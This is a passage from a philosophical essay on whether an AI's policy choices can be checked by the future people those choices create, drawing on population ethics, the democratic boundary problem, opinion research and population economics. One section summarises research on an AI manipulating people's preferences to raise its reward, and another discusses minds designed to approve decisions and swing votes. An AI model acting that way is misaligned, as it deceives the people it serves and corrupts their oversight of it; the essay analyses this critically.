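A similar difficulty arises whenever a democracy has to decide who may vote. In *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, Arrhenius (2004) gives the example of a treaty to settle the conflict in Northern Ireland, which could be put to voters in Northern Ireland alone or also to voters in the rest of the United Kingdom and in the Irish Republic. Unionists and nationalists may disagree about who should approve it even if all are sincere democrats. A vote on who should vote does not settle the disagreement, because someone must first decide who takes part in that vote.

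F. G. Whelan concluded in 1983 that democratic theory cannot resolve disputes over who belongs to a group, since the group must exist before it can use any method to make decisions. Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, calls this the problem of "constituting the demos", or deciding who the self-governing people are. In a later paper in *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (Bowman, 2022), Goodin quotes Whelan's admission that even if a community's procedures are impeccable, their results partly depend on earlier undemocratic decisions about who belongs to it.

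This problem is extreme in the new town. The AI's choice of policy determines who will be in the electorate that later judges the choice. Whether it chooses A or B, it creates 1,000 voters who owe their lives to that policy.

Arrhenius thinks Whelan gave up too early. He argues that democracy is an ideal as well as a practical method of making decisions, and that the ideal can include the principle that everyone a decision relevantly affects should have some influence over it. He imagines Americans voting to hold a nuclear test near the Mexican border instead of in Nevada, although the wind will carry the fallout into Mexico. The principle explains why that vote would be undemocratic even if every American took part.

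But the principle is hard to apply to the new town, because the policy determines who will be there to be affected. If only the people born under one policy count, that policy wins by 1,000 to none. If both groups count, the vote is a tie unless votes are weighted by how much each person has at stake, in which case B wins by 80,000 units to 50,000.

In *Future Generations*, Adler (2009) tentatively proposes a method that would produce this result. A person has a claim in favour of an outcome if they are better off in it than in the alternative, and someone who doesn't exist in an outcome counts as having a well-being of zero there. Adler also gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off. If we do that by adding up the square roots of each person's well-being, the totals are about 8,900 for B and 7,100 for A, so B still ranks higher. In another paper in the Bowman volume, Arrhenius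 suggests that "guardian angels" could vote on behalf of future people.

Both proposals could help an AI choose well in 2030, but neither supports the claim that newcomers will correct its choice later. Mexicans can protest the fallout, and Americans could give them a vote next time, but if the AI chooses A, the people who would have lived beside the park never become principals. Somebody would have to represent them before the decision, when only people already alive have power over the AI.

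### Wronged but not worse off

Courts have considered complaints from people who owe their existence to what they complain about. In a suit for "wrongful life", a child with a serious genetic disorder claims that medical staff failed to warn the parents of the risk or to test for it properly. Better care would have let the parents have a different child without the disorder, but it would not have cured this child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that most courts reject such claims, because negligence law requires the claimant to be worse off than they would have been without the negligence.

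Some philosophers think this requirement is too strict for morality. James Woodward discusses a ticket agent who refuses to sell Smith an airline ticket because of Smith's race. The plane crashes and kills everyone aboard, so the refusal saved Smith's life, but the agent still treated Smith unfairly. In 2003 Rahul Kumar similarly argued that people alive now can violate the rights of future people without harming them.

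In one of Kavka's cases, a couple accept $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over at birth to a rich man as a slave. Without the contract they would probably have had a different child or none, and the slave's life is, by assumption, worth living. The couple still violate the child's right not to be a slave, so the child has grounds for complaint.

Seana Shiffrin argues that an act can also harm someone without leaving them worse off overall. If someone drops a gold bar from the sky as a present and it hits you on the head, it harms you even though it makes you rich. Elizabeth Harman adds that creating a child who will suffer pain or disease causes the child to be in a bad state, whether or not the child could have existed without the pain or disease. Other philosophers hold that creating people harms them if it leaves them below a threshold of well-being that they ought to have.

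For the new town, everything depends on where the threshold lies:

| Threshold | People who can complain about A | People who can complain about B |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | None | None |
| 60 | 1,000 | None |
| 90 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With a threshold between 50 and 80, newcomers could object that the AI had chosen badly. With a lower one, nobody could object to either policy, and with a higher one, equally many people could object to each. The proposal therefore works best when a policy would leave people very badly off, since almost any reasonable threshold would protect them. If both policies give people good lives, the fact that one is much better may not give anyone grounds for complaint.

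Parfit describes such a case, called Lesser Depletion, in which people who live more than two centuries from now have a much higher quality of life than we do, but a lower one than different people would have had under Conservation. He believes that no plausible theory gives them a right to an even higher quality of life. So an AI that made the world steadily richer could waste enormous opportunities without violating the rights of anyone who exists because of its decisions.

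A second objection is that people can waive their rights. Parfit recalls a man who wrote angrily to *The Times* after a politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. The man's mother was 14 when he was born, and their early years were hard, but he was glad to be alive and found it outrageous to suggest that he should not have been born. If someone told him he had a right to a better start in life, he could reply that he waived it. Velleman answers that a child does not waive a birthright by being glad to be born. This answer is more convincing for the slave than for the letter writer, because the slave can be glad to be alive and still demand to be set free.

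The appeal to rights may also imply that too many acts are wrong. If an enslaved couple have a child, the child will be born a slave, but few people would say that the parents have acted wrongly. A proposal that focuses on exploitation handles this case better, because the couple who sign the contract profit unfairly from their child's slavery, while the enslaved couple do not. Exploitation also fits much of the AI's present-generation bias, since people in 2030 may choose A because it costs them less. But if they chose A through carelessness and gained nothing from it, they would not be exploiting the children, who would still have the same asthma.

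### Glad that it happened

Parfit's letter writer is glad to exist, and seems to infer that nobody should criticise the decision that led to his birth. That inference is weak. Suppose a careless driver breaks a woman's leg, and she marries a nurse she meets in hospital. Ten years later, she would not undo the accident if she could, because she would lose her marriage. But the driver was careless, and she could still have a legitimate complaint against him.

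The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise says that a person can have a legitimate complaint about how someone brought them into existence without wishing it hadn't happened. In the new town, then, an AI can't find out whether choosing A was right by asking people born under A whether they are glad A was chosen.

The comparison with the driver has a weakness, though. The woman had a healthy leg before the accident, so the driver injured her in the ordinary sense, and her later happiness only made up for it. The third child could not have had healthy lungs without the road, because without it they would not have existed. Being glad about something may not cancel a complaint, but this doesn't show that there was a complaint. To show that, the third child still needs a threshold, a right or some other way to explain how a decision can wrong someone without leaving them worse off.

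If the AI forecasts in 2030 that the people it creates will thank it, present people shouldn't treat that forecast as advance permission, because it would be true of A, B and almost any other policy they wanted permission for.

### Judging lives without comparing the same person

Parfit's own solution is that one choice can be worse than another without being worse for anyone. He imagines a 14-year-old girl who has a child and gives it a bad start in life. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child and given that child a better start. Most people who consider the case think it would have been better to wait, though her decision was not worse for the child she had.

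Parfit thinks the claim that waiting would have been better for "her child", meaning whichever child she has, only sounds like a familiar moral principle. He compares it with praising a general for always making his side the winning side, when the general might do this either by winning battles or by joining the enemy whenever he is about to lose. Similarly, an AI could claim to have made "the residents of 2060" better off by arranging for different, better-off people to be the residents.

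He proposes a different principle, Q, for same-number choices. Under Q, an outcome is worse if the people who live have a lower quality of life than the people who would have lived instead. Q implies that the girl should have waited and that B is better than A, even if no one has suffered a loss.

Parfit also thinks the objection to such a choice is as strong as it would be if the same people existed either way. He supports this with two medical programmes, of which a government can afford only one:

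- *Pregnancy testing* finds women with a condition that will disable the child they are carrying, and doctors treat it. Each year 1,000 children avoid the disability.
- *Preconception testing* finds women with a condition that would cause the same disability if they conceived now. It can't be treated but disappears within two months, so doctors advise them to wait. Each year 1,000 children are born without the disability instead of 1,000 different children with it.

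Parfit judges the programmes equally worthwhile, although he knows some people who disagree. Yet an AI that corrected its decisions in response to victims' complaints would treat the two programmes very differently. If the government cancelled pregnancy testing, 1,000 people a year could learn that it had denied them a cure, and the AI would be under pressure to restore the programme. Cancelling preconception testing would result in just as many disabled people, but none of them could say that the programme would have helped them, so the AI might never hear a complaint.

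Q applies even when nobody has a complaint, but it has two limitations. First, it does not cover different-number choices. Parfit accepts that a full solution needs a wider principle, which he calls Theory X and does not supply. Second, Q prevents the bias only if someone alive in 2030 builds it into the AI, which then chooses B before any newcomer arrives. If nobody does, newcomers can still appeal to Q when they judge what the AI did, and this leads to the best defence of premise 3.

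### Voting against the policy that made you

So far the people of 2060 have voted only on their own interests. Real voters also have views about what is fair, cruel or wasteful, and they can apply those views to the policy that created them. Someone born beside the motorway can say without contradiction, "I am glad to be here, but the AI should have built beside the park."

Parfit argues that people can accept that it would have been better if someone else had existed instead of them. If it would be better for the girl to wait before having a child, then years later it must still be true that waiting would have been better, which implies that it would have been better if a different child had existed. Parfit believes he could accept this if he were the child she actually had. It wouldn't mean that his existence was bad, or that he or his mother ought rationally to regret it. If she loves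 him, that is enough to make it reasonable for her not to.

People already judge the past in this way. The slave trade moved millions of people across an ocean, and many of their descendants would not exist without it. Those descendants still condemn it, and they don't have to work out first whether it left them personally worse off.

Newcomers may reach the right verdict through mistaken reasoning. Tim Mulgan suggests that two common mistakes cancel each other out. People assume that the same individuals will exist whatever we do, and that an act is wrong only if it makes somebody worse off. Together these mistakes lead them to condemn Depletion. Parfit did not become less concerned about future generations when he noticed the nonidentity problem, and he reports that many others didn't either, so an AI that explained the problem honestly would not necessarily weaken newcomers' objection.

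Newcomers can also condemn the policy without putting their own existence at risk, because by 2060 they have already been born. Stopping the AI from building another town beside a motorway would not change that. They may also benefit from repeal in ordinary ways. If the first town's traffic is still making them ill, they will be better off once the AI reroutes it. The nonidentity problem does not affect that comparison, because the same people will be alive either way.

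Newcomers can correct much of the bias this way. Suppose the country builds a town every thirty years, starting in 2030, and each town produces 1,000 people whose lives are worth 50 units each under A or 80 under B. Over five towns, the total is 250,000 units if the AI always chooses A and 400,000 if it always chooses B. If the AI chooses A in 2030 and newcomers make it choose B from 2060 onwards, the total is 370,000, so their vote recovers 80% of what the country would otherwise lose.

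If everyone lives 80 years and the population stays constant, people born since 2030 will make up three eighths of the population in 2060, counting children. Even if all of them support B, they will need just over a fifth of older people to join them for a majority. If B is more expensive, its supporters must also be willing to pay for it on behalf of unborn children who would have approved of A too, so the correction depends on what the voters of 2060 value.

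If they do choose B, future towns will be better, and the AI can still improve the lives of people in the first one. It can move the motorway underground or pay for asthma treatment. Under rolling inclusion, residents can demand these things because they are ill and their interests count equally, without having to prove that the 2030 decision wronged them.

The 30,000 units lost in the first round are harder to recover. Treatment may raise some residents' well-being, but the 1,000 people who would have lived beside the park will never be born. The people who chose A may also keep the money they saved. If the same children would have existed under either policy, they could have asked for compensation for being worse off, and their elders might have expected this and chosen B. If the policy changes which children exist, that claim fails unless the children fall below a threshold or can show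 that their elders exploited them. Newcomers can still tax older people to pay for the repairs, if enough of them are still alive and have money left. But the people choosing A in 2030 have less reason to fear this tax, because they can expect the children they create to be grateful.

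## Whether newcomers judge independently of those who created them

Suppose the third child, due in December 2026, grows up in the house outside the city, comes to love the fields behind it and at 20 tells the household AI that moving was the right decision. The parents may feel vindicated, but if they had stayed in the flat, the child might have come to love the city and approved of staying just as warmly. Premise 4 is that newcomers' judgment is independent of the decision under review. If people tend to like whatever their elders chose for them, giving newcomers equal weight mostly adds votes for what their elders decided.

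### How opinion changes between generations

New generations often disagree with old ones. In 1972 more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later so few did that the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, dropped the question. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) ask how such changes happen. Adults may change their minds, or older people may die and younger people with different views may replace them. The second process is called cohort replacement, a cohort being the people born in the same period. Kiley and Vaisey cite the demographer Norman Ryder, who recognized in 1965 that cohort replacement could transform a society even if no individual changed their mind.

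If adults changed their minds easily, the people of 2030 might correct their own bias and newcomers would matter less. Kiley and Vaisey tested whether adults change their minds, using 183 survey items on subjects from abortion to churchgoing. The data came from surveys between 2006 and 2014 in which each adult was interviewed three times over four years. Someone who has changed their mind should give a third answer closer to their second than to their first. For someone with a settled view who sometimes wavers or misreports it, the first and second answers should predict the third equally well.

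On 75 items, about 40% of the total, they found no sign of lasting change. On the other 108 they found some, but usually very little. For example, 257 of 2,259 people changed their answer on whether abortion should be legal after rape between the first and second interviews. If all these changes were temporary or errors, about 129 people would have given the new answer again in the third interview, and 147 did. So about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, seem to have changed their minds for good. This share did not exceed 5% on any item.

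There were exceptions. Many people changed their views on gay marriage while political leaders were changing theirs, but support for legalising marijuana grew mainly because younger cohorts replaced older ones. Of the 22 items on which age made a consistent difference, 14 showed more lasting change among younger adults and eight among older adults.

The same researchers then used a different statistical method in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021). They analysed each item separately in each group of respondents, which gave them 536 sets of answers. A model of settled views best fitted 71% of these sets, a model of lasting change best fitted 16%, and the rest were inconclusive.

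Four years is a short time to look for changes of mind. In *Change in personal culture over the life course*, Lersch (2023) challenged the conclusion with 428 measures from six longer-running surveys in five countries. The article reports strong evidence that people change persistently as they move through life, though these changes are small compared with the stable differences between people. A later paper, *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, attributes the disagreement to researchers' habit of asking whether people change instead of how much. Both sides' results are compatible with small, lasting changes in most adults, so newcomers remain an important source of new opinions.

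That supports premise 4 only partly. If people's views mostly settle before they are 18, they do so while other people choose their home, their school and perhaps their AI tutor. A generation can also reject its parents' views on marriage but share their view of the motorway it grew up beside. All the adults in the American surveys had grown up before anyone could ask a chatbot for its opinion.

### Learning from the AI under review

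Someone born in 2040 may learn about the housing plan of 2030 from the AI that drew it up. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) study a loop of this kind, in which a language model learns opinions from people, repeats them to its users, and then learns from the users it has influenced. They suspect that the loop makes opinions less diverse and can entrench false beliefs.

In their mathematical model, one AI and a number of people try to estimate an unknown quantity, such as the amount of a pollutant in a river. They all keep taking measurements, which contain random errors. People tell the AI what they now believe, and the AI combines these beliefs and announces the result. Each person treats the announcement as independent evidence and so counts their own opinion twice, because the announcement already includes it. The AI then learns from these overconfident people,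 and everyone counts the same opinions again.

Let *N* be the number of agents, including the AI. Let *λ*₁ be the AI's trust in each person's belief and *λ*₂ each person's trust in the AI, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. Qiu and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on

(*N* − 1) × *λ*₁ × *λ*₂.

If this is 1 or less, everyone eventually finds the true value. If it is more than 1, the group becomes ever more confident of a false value, however many measurements it takes. With 100 people and one AI, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough to cause this. Measurements add the same amount of evidence each round, but repetition alone multiplies confidence, roughly doubling it every round if trust is 0.2 in each direction.

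Fresh evidence may have little effect even on the opinion of the newcomer who gathers it. Suppose repetition has made the AI as confident as 1,000 independent measurements would justify. A newcomer who discounts that confidence by nine tenths will still treat the AI's view as equal to 100 measurements. If they take ten of their own, those ten will get only one eleventh of the weight in their opinion.

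The people in this model never notice that the AI is repeating their own views back to them. Qiu and colleagues accept that real people check facts, that AI systems have other sources of knowledge, and that people tend to trust each opinion in a group less as the group grows. Newcomers who knew about the loop could also discount the AI's confidence much more heavily. The theorem therefore shows how independence could fail but doesn't prove that it will.

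They also used the small language model GPT-4.1-Nano to simulate 100 people and an adviser. The simulated people took positions on four controversial questions from Reddit and repeatedly consulted the adviser, which had read everyone's positions. Opinion on each question ended up near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, including on one question where the average had started near 0.5. But 100 copies of one model are likely to be more alike than 100 people. The simulation also had no new generation, so it can't show whether newcomers would have broken the consensus or joined it.

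Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real users in WildChat, a collection of conversations from a website that gave access to OpenAI's GPT models. They analysed 837,989 conversations with 167,062 users over about a year. They extracted concepts from the users' messages, arranged them in a tree with related concepts close together, and scored the diversity of the messages from 0 (all concepts identical) to 1 (all unrelated). Their main analysis used the 2.5% of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion.

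Diversity fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to the less capable GPT-3.5-turbo. On the main measure, the trend in diversity turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, though the change at one of these dates was less clear on other measures. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures showed less diversity after updates, but only two of the effects were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and do not know why the drops happened. People may also type similar things into a chatbot while still disagreeing about politics.

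A real loss of diversity would weaken newcomers as a check even if each of them judged as well as before. Suppose 101 people vote on whether a plan was good, and each has a 60% chance of being right. If they err independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all take their opinion from the same AI that is right 60% of the time, the majority will also be right 60% of the time.

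### When changing people is easier than satisfying them

The loop that Qiu and colleagues describe can occur without anyone trying to change anyone's mind. But an AI that tries to satisfy people may have a reason to change what they want. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine a system that can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob hates the idea, so the system loses 100 points for the first one. But that first theory turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and the system gains 100 points for each later one. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, its total is positive after the third theory.

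They prove a more general result for simple cases in which the AI can permanently change someone's preferences. If the changed person would give higher ratings on average than the AI could ever get from the unchanged one, an AI that plans far enough ahead will make the change. For example, suppose an AI loses 30 points by bringing up a child to prefer screens to parks, then gains one point a year because screens are cheaper. It recovers the loss after 30 years. An AI that plans only a year ahead would leave the child's preferences alone, but one that serves people from birth until they are 80 would gain more than it lost.

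Making the AI short-sighted is only a partial remedy. Such a system is prone to showing clickbait because it ignores later harm, and clickbait also changes people by making them distrust what they are shown.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences an AI should serve. All of them either risk rewarding influence that people would object to or make the AI too cautious to be much use. One rule judges everything by the preferences the person has at the end. Carroll and colleagues warn that this rule gives an AI "carte blanche" to influence people, because it ignores any earlier objections. Newcomers who review a 2030 decision in 2060 will apply much the same rule, since they will judge the decision by the wishes they have by then.

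Bob at least had earlier preferences that someone could defend, whereas a newborn has no opinion about parks for the AI to override. Under the strictest of the eight rules, the AI may act only in ways that are at least as good as doing nothing, according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. That might protect Bob, but a newborn could grow up to want almost anything, so hardly any plan for a town or a school would satisfy this rule.

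The AI also cannot simply discover what a child really wants and leave that preference unchanged. Drawing on research in several fields, Kanwal and Tran argue in *Constructive Alignment* (2026) that people partly form their preferences through interaction with tools, institutions and one another. Even asking a question can affect the answer. For example, people view a medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear the equivalent figure for deaths.

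Kanwal and Tran therefore propose allowing an AI some influence, within limits. Designers would compare how a person's preferences develop with how they would have developed under some baseline, and cap both the total difference and the speed of change. For a child's education, the baseline might be a human tutor. Nobody has yet tested this framework, and a cap on total influence would still let an AI concentrate its influence on one subject. If a child has views on 100 subjects, the AI could use its whole allowance to shape the child's view of the one decision on which it expects the child to judge it.

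Another of their limits would be more useful for premise 4. It would forbid the AI to increase factual errors that affect what people want. The AI could teach the third child to enjoy living in the country, but not that traffic fumes are harmless.

### Minds designed to approve

The makers of a digital mind could choose its initial values in detail. A company could, for example, build 200 minds to sort waste and design them to love the work. The philosopher Steve Petersen has defended building willing servants like these, while the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza have objected to it.

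The case for the design is stronger than it may look. The minds get what they want, and unlike someone who brainwashes a human worker, the company has not overridden any earlier wishes. People don't choose their first desires either. But a mind whose interests matter as much as a person's should be able to care about them that much. If the 200 minds would happily let the company delete them to save a little electricity, their happiness makes the design look worse.

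Premise 4 fails for these minds whichever side is right. If the company had designed them for a more dangerous job, it would have designed them to love that job. Their approval is good evidence that the engineers succeeded. If it is sincere, it may also be evidence that they aren't suffering, which would matter a great deal in deciding how to treat them. But it is no evidence that creating them was a good decision. The defence works best if the designers can guarantee that the minds will be content, but with that guarantee, the minds would approve whether or not the decision was good.

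Under rolling inclusion, their approval would still count in a vote. Suppose 1,000 people review the company's waste policy, and 600 of them object. If the 200 minds become principals and all approve, the vote is tied at 600 each, and one more approving mind would give the policy a majority. The company could secure that majority by building enough minds before the review, without needing them to multiply after they arrive, as they would in the case of copying.

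One remedy would be to admit only minds that can question the purpose they were made for and choose another. Their approval would then mean more, but some of them might refuse to sort waste, which gives the company a reason to build obedient minds instead.

### Everyone has had an upbringing

The remark that people don't choose their first desires leads to a broader objection. If an opinion stops counting once somebody else has shaped it, nobody's opinion counts. Parents teach children to be fair, and schools teach them to tolerate people they dislike. Kanwal and Tran note that many institutions shape preferences deliberately, and trace the idea to Aristotle, who thought that moral education should train people's desires through habit.

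The objection is right that shaping alone cannot disqualify a judgment. A factory determines everything about a thermometer, and the thermometer can still be accurate. It would be useless if the factory had painted the needle at 20 degrees, because it would then show the same temperature in a colder room.

We can apply the same test to newcomers by asking whether they would have judged the decision differently if it had been a bad one. Someone with a strict upbringing can pass this test. Parents who teach their daughter to look for evidence and to speak up for people who are being hurt shape her deeply, but they also make her more likely to notice their own mistakes. If they teach her only that they are always right, her verdict on them is worthless.

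Independence in this sense is a matter of degree. Suppose that before anyone asks the newcomers, a decision is equally likely to have been good or bad. The chances in the second and third columns are invented, and the last two columns follow from them.

| Newcomer | Approves if it was good | Approves if it was bad | Chance it was good if they approve | Chance it was bad if they object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
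| Judges fairly well | 90% | 20% | 82% | 89% |
| Grew up to like what their elders chose | 95% | 80% | 54% | 80% |
| Designed to approve | 100% | 100% | 50% | They never object |

Newcomers who are heavily biased towards what they grew up with can still sometimes work as a check. They object so rarely that an objection from one of them is strong evidence of a problem, though their approval is very weak evidence that nothing is wrong. An AI that dismissed a few critics because most of their generation was content would be ignoring the more informative group.

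When the decision determined who exists, as in the new town, it is better to ask whether the people living under a bad decision, whoever they were, would have condemned it. Residents who approve only because they are glad to have been born fail this version of the test, even if nobody has manipulated them, but those who judge the town by its effects on health may pass.

A verdict can also vary for the wrong reason. The company could build minds that object to any policy that costs it money. They would condemn some decisions and approve others, but they would not help anyone harmed by a profitable policy. A newcomer's verdict therefore has to depend on how a decision affected people, including those who had no part in making it.

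A government could ask people from the motorway town to review plans for several unfamiliar towns, a few of which would clearly make their residents ill. If they approved the harmful plans as readily as the good ones, their approval of their own town would be weak evidence that it was good. Rejecting the harmful plans would be encouraging but not conclusive, since people often judge strangers' homes more impartially than the place where they grew up. An AI that knew about the test could also teach children to pass it while still praising their own town.

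Someone would have to decide which plans were bad, too. Illness is a fairly safe standard, because few people of any generation want asthma. Questions of value are harder, because if the people of 2030 wrote the answers, newcomers who had found a real moral mistake in their elders' thinking might fail for disagreeing. Nobody should therefore use the test to decide who gets a vote. The test is safer as a way to find out how much a large majority in favour of an old decision shows.

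A government could also try to prevent the problem by letting children learn from several AIs with different makers, and by keeping the AI that planned their town from teaching them about the town. If some children had only human teachers, researchers could compare their verdicts with those of other children. The people of 2030 would have to pay for these measures, each of which makes it more likely that newcomers will one day condemn what those people did.

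## How many people are created when only existing people count

Newcomers can judge only if they come into existence. Premise 5 is that everyone the AI neglected eventually will, and arithmetic can test part of this premise. Suppose an AI gives possible people less weight than existing people when it decides how many to create, then gives everyone it creates full weight from birth. If giving them full weight after birth undid the earlier discount, the population would end up as large as if the AI had given everyone full weight from the start.

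### A discount that ends at birth

The economist Partha Dasgupta has built a theory around such a discount. He starts from classical utilitarianism as the philosopher Henry Sidgwick stated it. Applied to population, this amounts to the total view, on which an outcome is better if it has a greater sum of well-being. Sidgwick judged outcomes from what he called the point of view of the universe, so someone who might be created counts as much as someone who already exists.

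Dasgupta calls his alternative Generation-Relative Utilitarianism in *Birth and Death* (2016), an essay that became the main part of his book *Time and the Generations*. He and S. J. Beard give a short mathematical version in *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations Vol. 4* (Roussos and Bowman, 2021). They argue that nobody occupies the universe's point of view, and that parents' choices affect population most. A couple thinking about another child may give that child's well-being less weight than their own, but they know that once the child is born, they will want to share what they have equally with it.

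The quantity they maximise is

*V* = *N*₀ × *U*(*C*) + *w* × *N*₁ × *U*(*C*).

Here *N*₀ is the number of people who already exist, *N*₁ is the number they might create, and *U*(*C*) is the well-being a person gets from consuming *C*. Everyone consumes an equal share, so *C* falls as *N*₁ rises. The weight *w*, which Dasgupta and Beard write as μ, lies between 0 and 1. If *w* were 1, the formula would express the total view.

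The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued that people may give their own interests somewhat more weight than other people's. Dasgupta and Beard allow much less, because their discount applies only to people who might never exist. The discount can justify having fewer children but not giving a child less to eat.

Rolling inclusion follows nearly the same pattern. It gives possible people no weight of their own, but an AI's principals may care how those people would fare, and *w* can represent how much the principals care.

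### Why the missing people stay missing

In this example, 100 founders share 1,000 units of goods a year equally with anyone they create, and nobody dies. Each person's well-being is the square root of their yearly consumption, minus 1. Someone who consumes 1 unit a year has a neutral life, and anything more makes life worth living. If the founders create nobody, each consumes 10 units and has a well-being of about 2.16.

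Each new person adds their own well-being but leaves less for everyone else. The best population therefore depends on how much weight the AI gives to people who don't exist yet:

| Weight of possible people (*w*) | Best population | Units each | Well-being each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 226 | 4.4 | 1.10 |
| 0.8 | 188 | 5.3 | 1.31 |
| 0.75 | 153 | 6.5 | 1.56 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 10.0 | 2.16 |

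If the weight is below about 0.73, the AI adds nobody. The table also shows the general result of Dasgupta's theory, which implies fewer people than the total view does, with more consumption per person.

If *w* is 0.8, the AI creates 88 people, who have the same share and weight as the founders from birth. The AI then considers whether to add anyone else. Growing from 188 to 250 would reduce the existing people's total well-being by about 58 units and give 62 new people one unit each. But those 62 are still only possible people, so the AI counts their 62 units as about 50. It therefore adds no one, and the population stays at 188 even though all 188 people are treated equally.

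The newcomers could change this if they cared more about possible people than the founders did. If they gave possible people a weight of 0.9, the population would grow from 188 to about 201. The weight would have to be about 0.88 to add even one person, and 1 to reach 250. Perhaps people who once counted for 0.8 would sympathise with others in that position, but adding people would now reduce their own share.

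This difference persists, but that does not show that 250 is the right number. Everyone is better off at 188 than at 250, and someone who rejects the total view may think 188 is better. Even on the total view, the loss is small, because the discount reduces the number of people by a quarter but total well-being by less than 2%, from 250 to about 246.

Possible people could have done better if proxies had voted for them. Arrhenius, in another paper in Roussos and Bowman's volume, shows that some versions of the principle that everyone affected should have influence lead to the total view if proxies represent possible people. In the vote on growing from 188 to 250 people, all 188 voters have a personal reason to vote no. If proxies also voted, and votes were weighted by what each person stood to gain or lose, the proxies would win by 62 to 58.

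### Smaller steps, fewer people

Admitting newcomers can even leave the population further from 250. If the founders still use a weight of 0.8 but create people one at a time, and the AI recalculates after each birth, the population stops growing at 141.

This happens because sharing with each new person also leaves the other newcomers with less. When the AI plans all 88 births together, it weights those losses at 0.8 because none of the 88 exists yet. When it adds people one at a time, it gives full weight to the losses of everyone born so far, so each person added makes the next a little harder to justify.

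Maskin's *Commentary on Partha Dasgupta's Birth and Death* discusses how one generation should plan for another's choices. Dasgupta treats these choices as a game between generations and looks for a Nash equilibrium, in which each generation takes the others' choices as given. Maskin agrees that later generations should decide for themselves, but recommends subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each generation expects later ones to respond to what it does.

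In the example, the founders want a population of 188, so they might create 20 people and assume that the next group will create the other 68. But the 120 people who then exist will count one another fully and create only 49, which brings the population to 169. Founders who foresaw this would create all 88 at once, before any newcomer had enough weight to object.

A discount on possible people does not always make the population smaller. Maskin also points out that there will be more people if families choose separately, because each gives less weight to the losses its children impose on others. In an extreme version of the example, each person decides alone whether to create someone, gives that person's well-being a weight of 0.8 and ignores everybody else's losses. They keep creating people until there are almost 1,000, each with hardly any well-being. By the total view's standard, one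 public AI might therefore create too few people, while a separate AI for each household might create far too many.

### From a hundred people to the whole planet

Unlike real founders, the 100 founders live forever. Dasgupta and Beard also consider a world in which generations replace one another. Half the population are adults, who produce goods, and half are children, who only consume them. Each generation has just enough children to replace itself. Everyone starts as a possible person with weight *w* and later becomes an adult with full weight, who applies the same discount to the next generation.

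They estimate very roughly that Earth could support 320 billion people if everyone consumed 1,500 international dollars' worth of goods a year (dollars adjusted for differences in prices). They take that as the level at which life is neutral. Under their simplest assumptions, the best level of consumption is

1,500 × [1 + (1 + *w*) / (2*w*)],

and the best population is 320 billion divided by the square of the expression in square brackets. The populations in the first and last rows below are theirs, and the middle rows follow from the same formula.

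| Weight of possible people | Best world population | Yearly consumption per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 billion | $3,000 |
| 0.8 | 71 billion | about $3,190 |
| 0.5 | 51 billion | $3,750 |
| 0.05 | 2.4 billion | $17,250 |

In the bottom row, every generation grows up with full equality, but the population stays at 2.4 billion because each generation starts discounting again when its turn to decide comes. Waiting for more generations therefore does not help.

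The estimates deserve little trust. Dasgupta and Beard call the weight of 0.05 "a lunge in the dark", and the table shows that a different weight changes the answer enormously. Their estimate of what Earth can sustain also relies on a crude measure of humanity's demands on nature.

Their evidence that the weight is low is also informal. Western parents devote a great deal of time and money to their children, especially children with special needs, but seem to give far less weight to children they decided not to have. Researchers could in principle estimate the weight from the rules couples use to decide when to stop having children, but Dasgupta and Beard know of no study that has done so. Such a study would have to distinguish couples who stop because they give another possible child little weight from couples who stop because of the cost, for example because they cannot afford a larger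 home. In the 100-person example, even people who give possible people full weight eventually stop having children.

### Comparing outcomes that contain different people

Economists often judge a change by whether it is a Pareto improvement, meaning that it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. This avoids adding up different people's well-being. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no Pareto improvement on it is possible.

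Golosov, Jones and Tertilt (2006), in *Efficiency with Endogenous Population Growth*, explain why this test fails when the population can vary. In one outcome, two people each consume one unit of a good. In the other, only one of them is born and consumes two units. That person prefers the second outcome, but we can't check whether the other person does, because the other person doesn't exist in that outcome and so can't be better or worse off.

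Golosov and colleagues propose two replacements:

- An outcome is *A-efficient* if there is no other feasible outcome in which everyone alive in both is at least as well off and at least one person alive in both is better off. The A stands for "alive".
- An outcome is *P-efficient* if there is no other feasible outcome that is at least as good for every potential person and better for at least one. The P stands for "populations". This definition requires a level of utility, roughly well-being or satisfaction, for people in outcomes where they are never born.

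Nobody can observe how good it is never to be born, so any value we assign it is somewhat arbitrary. If we assume that being alive is always better, P-efficiency can never show that a population is too large, because removing anyone makes that person worse off. P-efficiency also leaves many comparisons undecided. In the 100-person example, suppose never existing counts as zero and everyone cares only about their own well-being. Having 250 people instead of 100 would harm the founders, and having 100 instead of 250 would deprive 150 people of lives worth living, so neither population is better by this test. The A-comparison favors 100, because only the founders exist in both outcomes and they prefer it.

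Rolling inclusion is closer to A-efficiency. In slides on their paper, Golosov and colleagues show that an outcome is A-efficient if it alone maximises a weighted sum of the initial generation's utilities. An AI that serves only the people alive when it decides maximises such a sum.

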